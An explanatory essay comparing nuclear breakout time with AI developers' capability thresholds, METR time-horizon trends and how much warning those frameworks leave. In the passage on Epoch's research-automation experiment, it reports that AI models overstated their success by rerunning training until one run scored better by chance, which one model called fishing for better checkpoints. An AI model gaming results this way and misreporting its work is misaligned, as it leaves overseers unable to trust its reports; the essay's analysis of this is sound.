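Doubling the pace of progress means fitting what used to be two years of progress into one. Anthropic's example uses effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms. If each normally grows threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and at double the pace it would grow 81-fold.

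One biological threshold covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The other covers AI that could substitute for a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team developing a new weapon. There may be only hundreds of such specialists.

Crossing a threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

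OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also covers AI research. It describes the danger as "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models" (quoted in Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*). That danger is close to the concern behind AI breakout time.

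### How much warning the frameworks allow

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had an explicit margin. The company would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months, and would design the tests to trigger below the dangerous level. A fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and about 3.8 months if it grows 81-fold. A margin fixed in compute therefore gives half as much time when progress is twice as fast, so the three-month limit was a useful addition.

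By May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model under existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The 2026 version relies on regular reporting instead of a fixed distance. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. It concedes that it cannot yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

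A reporting schedule limits detection time, but it doesn't ensure that any time remains after detection. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework came closer to ensuring this. Its early warning tests had an alert level meant to show when a model might reach a critical ability before the next round of tests. How much time this left still depended on how well the company could predict progress between rounds.

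OpenAI's High level can serve as a warning before Critical, but the public may get little notice of the final step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

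Two weeks is about as long as Iran's breakout time in 2023, but unlike governments facing Iran, a company that sees a problem in its own model can stop training it that day without having to persuade a hostile government. Building the safeguards takes longer. Clymer and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 20 experts, estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend need over two years of preparation.

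One of their thresholds resembles a breakout time more closely than anything in the companies' frameworks. A developer crosses it when AI agents could quickly reach catastrophic abilities, for example within a year. The agents must be able to do this with help from no more than a handful of people with general technical skills, and with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. Catastrophic abilities are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

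A developer that waited for this threshold before starting two years of preparation could be a year too late. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by calling their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" and urging developers to prepare in advance. They also note that government institutes were testing models only before public release. A government might therefore learn of a dangerous internal model after the company had used it to build the next one.

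### What would play each part

A uranium breakout estimate is the remaining enrichment work divided by the enrichment rate, both of which are known. The next table lists what would have to replace each part in an estimate for AI.

| Part of the estimate | Uranium enrichment | AI research ability | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| End point | Enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | AI that can replace a company's researchers | AI that can replace a scarce specialist |
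| Unit of work | SWU | None agreed; hours of human work are one candidate | None agreed |
| Remaining work | Calculated from the stock | Unknown | Unknown, and people must still do laboratory work |
| Rate | Number of machines times output | Trend in test results | Change in how much successive models help people |
| Effect of progress on the rate | Almost none | Better AI can speed up research | Depends on how fast general AI improves |

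Capability thresholds differ most from breakout time in the case of biological weapons. Researchers can measure how much a model helps by comparing how people perform with and without it, but a result for one model doesn't show how fast that help is growing or how much more would be dangerous. The amount of help that would be dangerous also depends on the user, because a trained biologist and a beginner would need different amounts. The same model could therefore be past the threshold for one but not for the other.

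One possible unit for general AI ability, proposed by OpenAI, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of limits, judged partly by perplexity, and show at each one that their safeguards work before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity is a precise number that changes gradually, like the enrichment level of uranium, but no formula converts it into the work remaining before a model can run a research laboratory. OpenAI also left the exact limits open.

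### Evidence on the rate of progress

The best-known measure of the rate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time human experts take. METR gives the same tasks to people and to models, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take an expert ten hours, though it may need far less time to do them.

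*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The rest of the paper's title says these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

Some of the difficulty comes from a shortage of long tasks with good human timings. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gave METR's horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by March she thought this much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January prediction, although METR had changed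 the tasks, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The reanalysis did not test whether METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks. If it did, the doubling time could also be wrong.

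A steady doubling time also doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for AI barely changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An SWU, by contrast, measures the same effort at any enrichment level.

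METR's tasks also differ from much of a research laboratory's work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests from the November update that required more judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models are improving at this, however, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has no comparable doubling time for this kind of work.

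Records from inside the companies suggest a large gap between AI models' measured time horizons and their performance on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' tasks. At 80% reliability, the METR-based horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate the difference. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also reports a shortfall. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

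The rate may also be changing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential company data to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

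Anthropic's research threshold is also a doubling. If METR's central estimate is right, the company is roughly at the threshold, but the low end of METR's range would put it well short. METR's figure does not settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, because the baselines are not identical. Outsiders cannot examine the figure closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Uncertainty about whether a company has already reached a threshold is more basic than disagreement about how many months remain.

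### Evidence on the remaining work

Epoch AI tried to measure part of the gap between current AI and automated research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models had to invent a technique for the later stages of AI training. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. Each had to do everything from finding ideas to analysing the results, with 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

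GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training considerably. After adjusting for this and excluding improvements that broke the spirit of the task, the researchers put the figure at 15%. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2% in the full report by Owen (2026), which amounts to no useful improvement.

Both models overstated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An outsider who relied on the models' reports would have thought they were closer to automating research than they really were.

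The training data of two newer models probably included the human method, but they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye infer that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. This is good evidence that the models could not yet do a researcher's whole job, but weaker evidence about how long that will remain true, because the experiment covers one invention and the researchers think models a year older would have done far worse.

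The 15% measures one technique's performance against another's, so it also does not mean that Sol had done 15% of the work needed to automate research. The next model might invent something better than the human method, or fail at a different problem.

Neither METR's study nor Epoch's can be used to estimate the time left before AI reaches a defined danger. METR's study gives a rate of progress but doesn't identify the point at which AI would become dangerous. Epoch's study measures how far AI is from one human result, but not how quickly that distance is shrinking. Combining the two would not help, because METR measures hours of human work and Epoch measures a share of a performance gain.

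### How far an extrapolation spreads

An analyst could still choose an end point and extend METR's trend to it. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when it can do half of the tasks that take an expert a working month, about 167 hours. Someone else might choose a working year, about 2,000 hours. With a current horizon H, a threshold T and a doubling time D, the time remaining is:

**time = D × log₂(T/H)**

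From 27 hours, a working month is 2.6 doublings away and a working year is 6.2. The doubling time could be METR's recent 3.6 months, or about seven months, which is close to the average that Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025. Counting from 20 November 2026, the four combinations give these dates:

| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2027, after 9 months | June 2028, after 18 months |
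| One working year | October 2028, after 22 months | July 2030, after 43 months |

The earliest and latest dates are nearly three years apart. If the starting horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, each date would move by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. If the 33-fold gap that Naam found for OpenAI also applied here, the dates would move by 18 months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one, and the latest would be in 2033.

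The dates would come sooner if progress accelerated. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, models would reach tasks of one working year after 17 months instead of 22.

No study shows that AI becomes dangerous when its task horizon reaches a month or a year. A model might reach that horizon on programming tasks and still choose poor research questions, or a company might automate most of its research by giving models shorter tasks and supervising them well. Treaty drafters face the same difficulty when they set a limit on training compute.

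### Borrowing thresholds from the nuclear industry

Companies and governments have also looked to the nuclear industry for ways to set limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, summarises a discussion at the AI Action Summit between AI specialists and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. One section is headed "Beware the analogy". American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Participants doubted that anyone could set a comparable figure for AI, because the systems are new, keep changing and have so many uses, and there have been few past incidents.

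Some participants answered the complaint about novelty by pointing out that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is fair, but engineers could estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected behaviour can emerge at each new level of ability.

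The discussion was about accidents, not breakout. Analysts trust breakout time because they understand enrichment, so the shortage of past incidents matters less for it. AI companies have no comparable understanding.

A company that cannot calculate how far a model is from a dangerous level still has a practical reason to set a rough margin, because a test that triggers too early causes some delay, while one that triggers too late may leave no time to respond. On METR's trend, time horizons double every 3.6 months, so they grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 in the three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports. With a six-month gap, a test would have to trigger at less than a third of the dangerous level to be sure of catching a model on trend before it reached that level.

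Individual models can jump ahead of the trend. According to Cotra, the best measured horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. That is an increase by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.6 if it had followed the trend.

The margin would have to be far larger to leave time to prepare safeguards. Clymer and colleagues think most safeguards need two years, and at the recent rate, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that period. If models became dangerous at a time horizon of one working year, the warning threshold would have to be about 20 hours, which public models have already passed. If horizons instead doubled every seven months, the threshold would be about 185 hours, which public models have not reached.
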